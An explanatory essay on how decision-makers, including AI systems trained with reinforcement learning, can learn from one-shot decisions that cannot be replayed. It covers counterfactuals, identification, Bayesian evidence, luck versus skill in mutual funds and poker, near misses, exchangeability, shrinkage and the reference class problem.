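# Learning from one-shot real-world decisions that cannot be reset or replayed

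## What is a one-shot decision, and what would replay have supplied?

A one-shot decision is a choice made in a situation that occurs once and cannot be restored for another try, such as a patient agreeing to an operation or a board approving a merger. The decision-maker sees the result of one option, and what the others would have led to stays unknown. That result reflects both judgment and luck, which the learner has to separate without a second try. Organisations have always had to learn this way. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of their own past, and remarked that history is sometimes "not generous with experience". Machine learning now faces the same difficulty, because developers train some AI systems on what happens after the systems act in the world.

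### The basic terms

The *situation* is the circumstances in which the choice is made, including facts the decision-maker cannot see. An *option* is something the decision-maker could do. A *policy* is a rule, or a trained model, that maps situations to choices or to probabilities of choices. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor treating a patient. The patient's age, history and symptoms are the visible part of the situation, the treatment is the option, and the outcome is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

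*Decision quality* is how good the chosen option was in expectation, compared with the alternatives, given the information available at the time. It is distinct from the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information is irrelevant to a decision's quality if it arrives only afterward. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds.

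Suppose an adviser, either a person or an AI system, has to choose a supplier for an order that a firm will place only once. On the information available, supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.8 and supplier B with probability 0.7. They cost the same, and the firm cares only about punctuality. If an on-time delivery scores 1 and a late one scores 0, the expected score is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. Choosing A is therefore the better decision by 0.1, and neither a late delivery from A (probability 0.2) nor an on-time delivery from B (probability 0.7) would change that.

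### Only one of the two results

Y(A) is the result that supplier A would produce on this order, and Y(B) is the result that supplier B would produce. These are *potential outcomes*, the results each option would have in this situation whether or not anyone takes it. The notation belongs to a model of causation that the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out the model in simplified form. The effect of choosing A rather than B for this order is Y(A) − Y(B), which can be 1, 0 or −1.

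Nobody can ever measure that difference, because no one can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a pupil, a plot of land, or here an order. Suppose the adviser picks A and the goods arrive on time, so Y(A) = 1. B might also have been on time, in which case the choice made no difference, or B might have been late, in which case choosing A prevented a delay. The firm's records look identical either way, because they don't include the result B would have produced, which is called the *counterfactual*.

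Stef van Buuren gives a harsher example in *Problem of causal inference*. A patient, Joyce, would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn that she would have died three years sooner with the surgery. At least half of the information needed to calculate a treatment's effect on an individual is always missing.

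Holland noted that this does not make causal knowledge impossible, and his two contrasting cases show what a second try depends on. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off will feel entitled to say what the switch does in that room. That inference rests on *temporal stability*, meaning that the response does not depend on when the person flicks the switch, and *causal transience*, meaning that the first flick leaves the room unchanged for the second. Neither assumption is strictly testable, and a bulb that had been flickering on its own would cast doubt on them, but for a light switch they are plausible. In the other case, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. She cannot then take the standard programme from the same starting point, because she is a year older and knows some arithmetic. The supplier order cannot be repeated under the same conditions either, because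 once the goods are in the warehouse, the firm no longer has the need that prompted the order.

*Replay* means returning to the same situation to repeat a choice or try another one. Outside a computer, this is possible only to the extent that the situation stays the same over time (stability) and the effects of the first choice wear off (transience).

### What the adviser would gain from going back

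If the adviser could return to the morning of the order as often as it liked, the most obvious gain would be repeated draws. One late delivery from A is weak evidence about A, but over many replays the share of on-time deliveries would settle near 0.8. The adviser would need about 150 replays with each supplier for the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 to reach two standard errors.

To test the quality of the decision, a replay of "the same situation" should restore what the adviser knew and let everything else vary as it might have. The 0.8 may describe chance that is still open when the order goes out, such as weather on the road, or the adviser's ignorance of something already settled, such as a strike that A's workers voted for the night before. If the strike was already settled, an exact replay would produce the same late delivery every time, and a hundred late deliveries in a row would be no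 evidence of bad judgment.

Replay would also supply a *baseline*, the expected result from this situation, to compare with the actual result. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, give the standard definitions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *value* of a situation under a policy is the expected total reward from there on. The *action-value* of an option is the expected total reward if the system takes that option now and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of the option is its action-value minus the value of the situation.

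For an adviser who picks A or B by tossing a coin, the value of the situation is 0.75, the advantage of A is +0.05 and the advantage of B is −0.05. Individual results are far noisier. Measured against the 0.75 baseline, an on-time delivery counts +0.25 and a late one −0.75, whichever supplier made it. A's advantage appears only in the average over many orders with A, which is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.75 = +0.05.

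Finally, replay would supply results for the other option, which the Fundamental Problem rules out for a real order. The adviser could choose B on some of the replays and see what B does from the same starting point. Without those results, even a perfect estimate of A's reliability would not be enough to compare A with B.

### A mathematics problem can be tried again

Training a language model on mathematics provides all of this easily. The situation is the text of a problem. The model produces a *rollout*, one complete attempt at the problem, ending in a final answer, and a program checks the answer. Then the model starts again from the same text, which the first attempt has not changed.

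Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, requires several answers to the same prompt. According to *RM-R1* (2025), it uses their average reward as the baseline. The formula in *RePO* (2025) subtracts that average from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An order to a supplier happens only once, so its group contains a single result. The average equals that result, and the difference is zero whether the goods came on time or late.

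A language model can also restart from the middle of an attempt. The state of a half-finished solution is just the text so far, so feeding that text back in restores it completely. *VinePPO* (2024) builds its method on this property. Samanta and colleagues had models find the first faulty step in a failed solution, return to the point just before it and continue several times from there. Everything before that point is the same, so differences between the continuations come from what the model did after it. On a coding benchmark, models trained this way learned two to three times faster than models trained with GRPO or with returns to random points.

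Their theoretical analysis indicates how much it helps to choose which states to return to. If only a fraction *p* of the states a model passes through offer a clearly better move, returning to those states alone cuts the number of samples their guarantee requires by a factor of 1/*p*². When that fraction is one in ten, the guarantee requires a hundredth as many samples. The adviser with the supplier order cannot return to any state.

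### Three ways for a decision to be unrepeatable

People call a decision "unique" for different reasons, and the reasons have different consequences for learning.

Often the exact situation will not recur, but similar ones will. This is true of most medical treatment. Joyce's case happens once, but other patients have the same disease, and an irreversible operation on one patient does not change the next. Similarly, a user can't unread a coding assistant's reply, but thousands of other users are asking for similar things. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses users' reactions to train its model, Composer. They explain that the company usually trains coding models in simulated environments, but that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on live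 reactions avoids that problem, but they report that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches of interactions. Each reaction happens once, and the learning comes from pooling, which means using other situations to learn about this one.

Sometimes even the kind of situation is new. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, treats the general problem as extrapolation, which means predicting a result under conditions when neither they nor anything close to them could appear in the data. Two models can fit every past case equally well but disagree about the new one, and collecting more past cases won't show which is right. Manski calls a model's failure in this unobserved region "inherently not detectable". Novelty comes in degrees. When COVID-19 reached the United Kingdom in early 2020, epidemics were familiar, but the transmission rate of this virus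 and the public's response to a lockdown were not.

A decision may also change the world so much that the situation it came from no longer exists. The economist G. L. S. Shackle called such choices crucial, self-destructive experiments. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, applies the idea to the launch of a business or a new product. Competitors respond, others respond to them, and some of the possibilities that prompted the launch disappear. A merger also fits this description. There are plenty of other mergers to learn from, but the same two firms will not merge again, and their rivals have already adjusted. Crisis decisions tend to combine all the difficulties. Derbyshire cites an estimate that a strict British quarantine one week earlier in the spring would have saved 23,000 lives, but nobody could observe that outcome.

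A decision can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A company that tries an unheard-of working schedule for a month may be doing something quite new, but it can still go back to its old schedule. The supplier order, as described, meets only the mildest condition, because the firm will not place it again but other firms place similar orders every day. If the order were so large that the losing supplier went bankrupt, it would start to resemble Shackle's experiments.

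Derbyshire also objects to judging such decisions by expected value at all, because an expected number of deaths is an average over infinitely many similar pandemics, while a government has to live with the actual number in one. The point about averaging doesn't rule out judging the quality of a decision. A probability of 0.8 can express how confident the adviser should be about a single order, and 0.8 is still better than 0.7 even if there is never another order. Shackle's deeper objection is harder to answer. Probabilities require a list of possible outcomes, and a decision that changes its surroundings can produce outcomes nobody listed. The supplier example avoids this problem by giving the probabilities at the start.

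### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Whether more results would help a learner who has only a few depends on what the learner wants to know. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix its value. In lecture slides on a survey by the econometrician Arthur Lewbel, Heckman (2023) describes the core of identification as "being uniquely determined from the observable population that generates the data".

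Suppose the adviser has records of many earlier orders of the same kind, and the firm used A in every one. Twenty such orders give A's on-time rate with a standard error of about 0.09, and two thousand reduce the error to about 0.009. A's rate is identified, so an adviser with only twenty orders just needs more data to estimate it more precisely. B's rate is not identified, because even a million more orders with A would be compatible with B always delivering on time or never doing so.

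Identification can also be partial. Suppose the firm used A for 900 of 1,000 orders and B for the other 100, of which 70 arrived on time. If B had handled all 1,000, between 70 and 970 would have arrived on time, or 7% to 97%, because the records don't show how B would have handled A's 900. An assumption, such as that the firm chose suppliers at random, could narrow this range to a single figure, but the records alone could not. Taufiq's doctor has the same problem when an unrecorded illness affects both which treatment patients receive and how well they recover. Having few patient records adds statistical uncertainty, and more records would reduce only that uncertainty.

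Manski (1992) treats identification as the core problem of the social sciences because bigger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make but permit no new ones. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) still writes that identification problems are often the dominant difficulty in empirical work, and that they persist as the sample grows without bound. Replay obscures the difference between having too little data and lacking the right kind, because it fixes both. Repeating A gives more data about A, and switching to B gives the missing data about B. When a real order has already gone to A, the firm has one result for A and none for B.

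## How much can be learned from a single outcome?

When a firm cannot repeat a supplier order, it has only one delivery to learn from, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence. Suppose the firm's owner knows that supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.8 and supplier B with probability 0.7, but doesn't know which one the adviser chose. An on-time delivery favours A by 8 to 7, which is called the *likelihood ratio*. Under Bayes' rule, the owner multiplies the odds before the delivery by this ratio to get the odds after it. If the odds were even before, the owner should now believe with 53% probability that the adviser chose A. A late delivery, with probability 0.2 under A and 0.3 under B, would favour B by 3 to 2 and lower the probability of A from 50% to 40%.

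Neither result changes the owner's beliefs much. The delivery provides about 0.01 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

The late delivery is the stronger evidence of the two. People seem to think the opposite. *Learning in a noisy world* (2026) reports pilot data in which people took successes to be more informative because they assumed that noise affects failures more. Poker players call the wider habit of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", and Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026) finds it among statisticians too.

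A single outcome can be strong evidence if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose one in 100,000 bridges designed by competent engineers collapses within ten years, compared with one in 100 designed by incompetent engineers. A collapse within ten years then favours incompetence by 1,000 to 1, but ten years without a collapse favours competence by only 1.01 to 1. This is why errors that show up only in rare disasters are hard to learn about. The supplier order provides little evidence whatever its outcome, because the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.7, are close.

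### How many deliveries would be enough

Likelihood ratios from independent orders multiply. If the adviser used one supplier for a hundred orders and 80 arrived on time, the evidence would favour A by about 13 to 1.

A firm planning a proper test would need slightly more. Suppose it knows from a long record that B's rate is 0.7, and it wants to find out whether A is better. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring A better when A's rate is also 0.7, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if A's rate is 0.8. The number of orders it needs from A is

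n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. So the firm needs about 120 orders.

If the firm knows neither rate, it has to estimate both. It also doesn't know in advance which supplier is better, so it has to guard against errors in both directions, which raises 1.645 to 1.960. The formula becomes

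n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

orders with each supplier, or 580 in all. This is nearly double the 150 replays at which the expected gap reaches two standard errors, because with only 150 the firm would miss the difference about half the time.

The number of orders needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two probabilities. Distinguishing 0.75 from a known 0.7 takes about 500 orders, and distinguishing 0.71 takes about 13,000. Missing a gap of 0.01 may matter little to the firm, since it means only one extra late delivery in every hundred orders, but the same gap is large if the outcome is a patient's death.

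All these figures assume that orders are independent. If a port strike delays fifty orders at once, those delays are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

### Luck and skill among fund managers

Mutual funds should be an easier case, because a fund reports a return every month, often for many years, and thousands of managers attempt the same task. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied 3,156 actively managed American equity funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. They measured each fund by its *alpha*, which is its average return minus that of a comparable passive portfolio. Among so many funds, some will have a high alpha by chance.

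To see how much funds' alphas would vary by chance alone, they simulated a world in which no manager was better than any other. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which kept the ups and downs but set the true alpha to zero. Then they drew 273 months at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's alpha on those months. They did this 10,000 times. Each draw used the same months for all funds, because funds tend to rise and fall together and ignoring this would make the results look more certain than they are. Cochrane explains in notes on the paper that if average returns differ across funds by more than luck can account for, some of the difference is skill.

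After fees, about 30% of the funds had a positive alpha. Fama and French ranked the funds by alpha relative to its margin of error, and those around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year during their time in the sample. But the 90th percentile was even higher in about 90% of the simulations, where every manager had exactly enough skill to cover costs. Most of the 30% were therefore lucky. Some managers in the top 3% probably had enough skill to more than cover their costs, but nothing in their records distinguished them from unskilled managers with very good luck. The estimated alpha of the top 3% as a group was about zero.

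Fama and French then added the fees back and estimated how much skill must vary across funds to reproduce the actual spread of results. They gave each simulated fund a true alpha from a normal distribution and varied the distribution's width. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best, and they could rule out values below 0.75% or above 1.75%. The average standard error of a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, almost three times the spread in skill. On these figures, if a fund beats its benchmark by 3.4% a year before fees, the best estimate of its true alpha is only about 0.4%. The average fund had 112 months of data and would need roughly 70 years for its standard error to fall to 1.25%.

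The study thus estimated fairly precisely how much skill varies among managers, but it revealed very little about which managers are skilled. Results from thousands of decision-makers can be used to estimate that variation, but the firm needs many results from a single adviser to evaluate that adviser.

Later researchers have disagreed more about how to test for skill than about how hard it is to detect. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied two versions of the test to British funds: Fama and French's, and one by Kosowski and colleagues that pools results over time and gives narrower margins of error. After fees, the average manager failed to outperform under either version. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to do better than luck under the Kosowski version, and all of them failed under Fama and French's. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, by Harvey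 and Liu, re-examined both tests and found that Fama and French's can miss managers with real skill, while the Kosowski version finds skill too often. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), criticised a related method for classing many funds with substantial positive or negative alphas as having none. Fund returns are so noisy that a test can easily overlook a real difference, even with decades of monthly data, so a finding of "no evidence of skill" does not establish that skill is absent.

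### Getting more out of one event

An event has many features besides its final result, and March and colleagues asked how organisations use them when they have one case or none. They describe two broad strategies: experiencing the event more richly, and simulating experience the organisation has not had.

The simplest way to learn more from an event is to observe more aspects of it. A firm that records deliveries only as "on time" or "late" loses the number of days each one took. If delivery times follow a normal curve with the same spread for both suppliers, recording the days would cut the orders needed to distinguish A from a known B from about 120 to about 60. Each order would still provide only about as much information as two recorded as "on time" or "late". The firm could also find out why a delivery was late. If the supplier had promised the same lorry to two customers, the firm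 would learn something about the supplier that a count of late deliveries would take a long time to reveal.

Repeated observations of one event give less information than observations of separate events, because the same chance factors affect all of them. A storm that delays a delivery, for example, can also damage the packaging and keep the driver from answering the phone. If ten measurements of the delivery have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further measurements would bring the total above 2.

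March and colleagues also suggest gathering several interpretations of the same event. The buyer may blame the supplier for a late delivery, the warehouse may blame an incomplete order form, and the supplier may blame customs. Each account gives the firm something different to check. March and colleagues also argue that an organisation can learn from experience what it wants. A firm that thought it cared only about punctuality may discover after a late delivery that the delay cost nothing, but that it badly needed advance warning.

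The second strategy is to study events that almost happened or could have happened. *Near-histories* are events that almost happened, such as a collision between two aircraft that passed too close together. *Hypothetical histories* are worked-out accounts of how events might have gone, which an organisation can now also produce by computer simulation. Near-histories are more common than disasters, so they provide more cases to study. If one close pass in a thousand ends in a collision, an airline that studies close passes has a thousand times as many cases as one that studies only collisions. The airline still needs to know that fraction, though, and can't learn it from close passes alone. For example, a new warning system might halve the number of close passes without changing the number of collisions, if it prevented only the close passes that pilots would have corrected anyway.

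March and colleagues distinguish *reliability*, where members of an organisation share an interpretation, from *validity*, where the interpretation is correct. A shared interpretation can be wrong. A confident manager can persuade everyone that the supplier was at fault, and their agreement adds no evidence if they are all relying on the manager's account. Observing an outcome in more detail can also mislead. If a reviewer looks at twenty unrelated details of a delivery, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the reviewer can then build a story around it. March and colleagues conclude that the methods they observed do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival.

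*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a later perspective on the same problem, attributes much of the difficulty to prior beliefs. People facing a rare event see its peculiarities and outside interference, and fall back on wishful thinking or their existing beliefs. They are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. Relying on prior beliefs is partly justified under Bayes' rule, since an owner who was 99% sure that the adviser had chosen A should still be 98.5% sure after a late delivery. A single case gives an observer no good way to distinguish this owner from one who ignores evidence altogether. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* nevertheless concludes that active efforts to learn from such events can bring significant benefits.

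### Subtracting luck when the odds are known

An observer who knows which part of a result came from chance, and knows the odds, can subtract that part. Suppose storms close the roads during a quarter of a firm's orders. Supplier A delivers on time in 20% of storms and always in clear weather, so its overall rate is 0.8. A storm lowers the expected score from 0.8 to 0.2, so the firm adds 0.6 to the score. Clear weather raises the expected score to 1, so the firm subtracts 0.2. An on-time delivery in clear weather now scores 0.8, a late one in a storm scores 0.6, and an on-time one in a storm scores 1.6. The average is still 0.8, but the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the firm needs only a quarter as many orders for the same precision.

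Poker is the best-developed application, because the odds of every card are known. Luck also hides skill in poker for a very long time. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. A later program, Libratus, played four professionals from morning to evening for 20 days, for a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

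Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a method for getting more from each hand. It requires a *value function*, a rough estimate of how much a player can expect to win from any position in the game. It works in three ways:

- When the dealer turns a card, the method subtracts the estimated value of the position after that card and adds the average over all the cards that could have come. A player who wins with lucky cards gets less credit.
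- A good poker player also makes some choices at random, to stay unpredictable. If the evaluators know the player's strategy, as they do for a computer program, they can treat those choices like cards and remove that luck too.
- The opponent cannot see the player's private cards, and so would have acted the same way if the player had held others. The method averages over all the hands the player could have held, weighted by how likely each was given the player's actions.

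Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections average exactly zero, however poor the value function is. A bad value function therefore leaves more noise in the estimate but doesn't bias it in anyone's favour. Players cannot improve their measured score by playing to suit the method.

In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of a program, the standard deviation per hand fell by about 68%, from 26.0 chips to 8.1. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it by only 18%. Since the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, evaluators could reach the same conclusion with about a tenth of the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats these figures and adds that the technique was even more effective in evaluating DeepStack, another poker program.

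The effect was larger in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, where Burch and colleagues could calculate nearly perfect values for two copies of the same program. Adjusting the results using one player's strategy cut the standard deviation by 99.8%, from 3.5 chips to 0.006, which made a single adjusted hand about as informative as 300,000 ordinary hands. But most of that information came from the value function, which they had obtained by solving the game beforehand. When one player instead called or raised at random, the values fitted less well, and the standard deviation fell by 48% to 75%.

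Most real decisions lack what makes this possible. First, the assumed odds may be wrong. Suppose the firm thinks storms affect 10% of orders when the true figure is 25%. Its corrections no longer average zero, and A's adjusted rate comes out at 0.92 instead of 0.8, an error larger than the difference between A and B. Nobody publishes the probability of a strike at a particular factory, or of a rival's response to a merger, and one event does little to correct a wrong guess.

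It is also often unclear what counts as luck. The cards dealt in poker don't depend on how well the player plays, but if A's lorry breaks down, that may be bad luck or the result of poor maintenance that a careful adviser would have discovered. In the second case, a firm that subtracts the breakdown as luck excuses the mistake it wanted to detect. The fund studies face a milder form of this problem. Alpha adjusts for luck by removing the part of a fund's return that comes from the market as a whole, but the researchers have to estimate each fund's exposure to the market from past returns. After that adjustment, the standard error was still 3.4% a year.

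Even in poker, the method estimates only how well a strategy does on average. It doesn't identify which hand the player should have folded. Comparing folding with playing on in that hand would require a value function that the evaluators can trust for both options.

### A narrow escape can look like a success

A near miss is a bad result that only chance prevented. It should be especially useful to a learner with few cases, because it gives evidence of danger without the damage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed that people usually fail to learn from near misses, and that managers count them as successes and then feel safer.

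In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Students and NASA staff rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager of the failed mission differently from both. A second set of studies tested what people do next. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data about past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. This group more often chose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and their results suggest that near misses lowered the felt risk without lowering the calculated risk by as much.

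Feeling somewhat safer after surviving a hazard can be reasonable, depending on what the person records. Suppose a firm's supplier is either sound or overstretched. A sound supplier delivers late 1% of the time, has a narrow escape 2% of the time and delivers comfortably otherwise. An overstretched one delivers late 25% of the time and has a narrow escape 30% of the time. This month's goods arrived on time, but only because another customer cancelled and freed a lorry. If the firm records "on time", the evidence favours a sound supplier by 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. If it records "narrow escape", the evidence favours an overstretched supplier by 15 to 1.

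How people describe the event to themselves also seems to matter in practice. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on why people are often underprepared for hazards they know about, such as hurricanes. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. The effect reversed when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

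Airlines have an elaborate system for collecting near misses, but they too learn from them selectively. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study by Madsen and co-authors, which found that airlines learned from a near miss if it fell into a recognised category that had caused accidents before. Their ability to learn from a single near miss therefore depended largely on earlier accidents on other flights, and they risked learning nothing from other kinds of near miss. As an example of what can happen when they don't learn, the study gives Southwest Flight 1455, which in March 2000 crashed through a metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, and crossed a street. Madsen and co-authors cite the crash investigation as a case of "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes routine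 because nothing bad seems to come of it.

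## When can other situations stand in for this one?

A firm with a single delivery to learn from can usually find records of other deliveries. Using those records is a form of pooling, and most substitutes for replay rely on it. A baseline learned from past cases, an analysis of logged decisions and a simulator fitted to data all apply results from some situations to others. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) describe all statistical inference as a step from a population or sample to a new individual, and ask what justifies that step.

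### Exchangeable cases

One answer is *exchangeability*, an idea from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Cases are exchangeable for an observer who, before seeing the results, knows nothing relevant that distinguishes one case from another. Swapping the cases then leaves the probability of any pattern of results unchanged. Suppose a firm has placed 20 orders and is about to place another. If it has no reason to think one order is more likely to be late than another, it should give "only the third order is late" the same probability as "only the twenty-first is late". It can then use the results of the first 20 orders to predict the next.

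Exchangeable orders don't have to be independent. If each order independently had a known 0.8 chance of arriving on time, the firm would learn nothing about the next order from past deliveries. The firm learns because the orders share an unknown on-time rate, and each delivery is evidence about that rate.

The cases don't have to be alike either. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) notes that statisticians once thought pooling needed a strong justification from the subject matter. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. But schools can differ widely and still be exchangeable for an analyst who can't tell which are the better ones. Kempthorne's objection does apply if the records show which pupils each school has, because the analyst should then use that information. One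 way is to treat schools as exchangeable only with others that have similar pupils. This is a form of *partial exchangeability*, which Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability prediction*, review as a basis for forecasting.

### How far one result should move the estimate

Suppose 15 of the firm's 20 earlier orders arrived on time. With no other information, the firm estimates the on-time rate at 0.75. If the next order is on time, the estimate rises to 16/21, or 0.76. If it is late, the estimate falls to 15/21, or 0.71. A late delivery moves the estimate three times as far because it counts as 0 and an on-time delivery counts as 1, and 0 is three times as far from 0.75 as 1 is.

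This calculation assumes that all the orders have the same rate. If each supplier has its own rate, a firm that has just received its first delivery from a new supplier could go to either of two extremes. It could ignore other suppliers and put the new one's rate at 0 or 1, or it could ignore the delivery and use the average for all suppliers. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between them:

estimate = w × (this supplier's average) + (1 − w) × (average of all suppliers)

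w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true rates across suppliers, σ is the standard deviation of a single result around its supplier's rate, and n is the number of deliveries from this supplier. Statisticians call the pull towards the overall average *shrinkage*. For one delivery and an overall average of 0.75, the weight w is τ²/0.1875.

| Spread of true rates (τ) | Weight on one delivery | Estimate if on time | Estimate if late |
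|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1/208 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| 0.094 | 1/21 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The more suppliers vary, the more worrying a late delivery from one of them is, and if they are all much the same, it is almost worthless as evidence about that supplier. With a spread of 0.094, experience with suppliers in general counts for as much as 20 deliveries from this one. The same formula produced the earlier estimate of a mutual fund's true alpha, giving the fund's own record a weight of only 0.12.

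The firm cannot estimate τ from one delivery. It needs several deliveries from each of many suppliers, and for a new kind of decision those data may not exist. The formula also shrinks every record by the same proportion, which suits rates that roughly follow a normal curve. If a few suppliers are far better or worse than the rest, an extreme record is more likely to reflect a real difference and should be shrunk less.

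### One order, several success rates

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards a group average, but any case belongs to many groups. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) adapt the philosopher Alan Hájek's (2007) definition of the *reference class problem*. They say it arises when a case belongs to two classes with different success rates and neither class contains the other.

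Suppose the adviser has to estimate supplier A's chance of delivering on time from its records, and the order is for glassware due in December. A delivered 90 of its 100 glassware orders on time, but only 30 of its 50 December orders. B's on-time rate is 0.7 whichever type of order is counted, so A looks better than B on glassware orders (0.9 to 0.7) but worse on December orders (0.6 to 0.7). A has had only three orders for glassware in December. Two were on time, which gives a rate of 0.67 with a standard error of 0.27. No past order is identical to this one in every respect.

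Narrower classes reduce bias, the error from including cases that differ from this one, but they increase variance, the error from having few cases. Suppose the true rate for this order is 0.8. A class of 400 loosely similar orders with a rate of 0.7 gives a typical error of about 0.10, nearly all of it from bias. Four very similar orders with a rate of 0.8 give a typical error of 0.20, all of it from variance. Fifty fairly similar orders with a rate of 0.75 give the smallest error of the three, about 0.08. The adviser can't do this calculation for a real order, because it requires knowing the true rate.

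A forecaster with many cases can find a good compromise by trial and error. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* predicts a company's earnings from those of companies with similar recent histories. In data from 1979 to 1995, the forecasts were most accurate when they used two years of earnings to find the 90 closest matches. Using longer histories made the matches more specific but did not improve the forecasts.

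With only one case to predict, there may be no way to choose. Roth and Tolbert retell a legal puzzle about a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 people paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that Alfred did not pay is 0.99 judging by the whole crowd, 0.1 judging by the Scouts and 0.33 judging by the Canadians. (These exact totals do in fact settle the matter. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians can fit among ten payers only if someone is both, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return.)

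Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit the available records equally well, but for 2,000 orders one predicts an on-time rate of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Those 2,000 orders are themselves a reference class. If 65% of them arrived on time, the first model is badly wrong about that class, and its owner can correct it. Repeating this removes most of the large disagreements. The models can still both predict 0.75 for a mixture of orders whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.6 if no record distinguishes them. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any individual prediction. They also point out that training a machine-learning model amounts to finding such groupings automatically, so the same difficulty affects the value models that supply baselines in reinforcement learning.

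### Weighting past cases by similarity

A reference class counts each past case fully or not at all. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, instead allow degrees of similarity. Their chooser gives option *a* the value

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose *a*. The present problem is *p*, the past problem is *q* and the result was *r*. The function *s* measures how similar the two problems are, and *u* measures how good the result was. The chooser then takes the option with the highest total.

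The theory does not start from probabilities or a list of possible states of the world, as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) pointed out in a working paper of the same title. That makes it attractive for decisions whose outcomes nobody can list in advance, the kind that worried Shackle. It also scores each option on a separate set of cases, so A's total comes only from orders with A, and an option nobody has tried gets zero.

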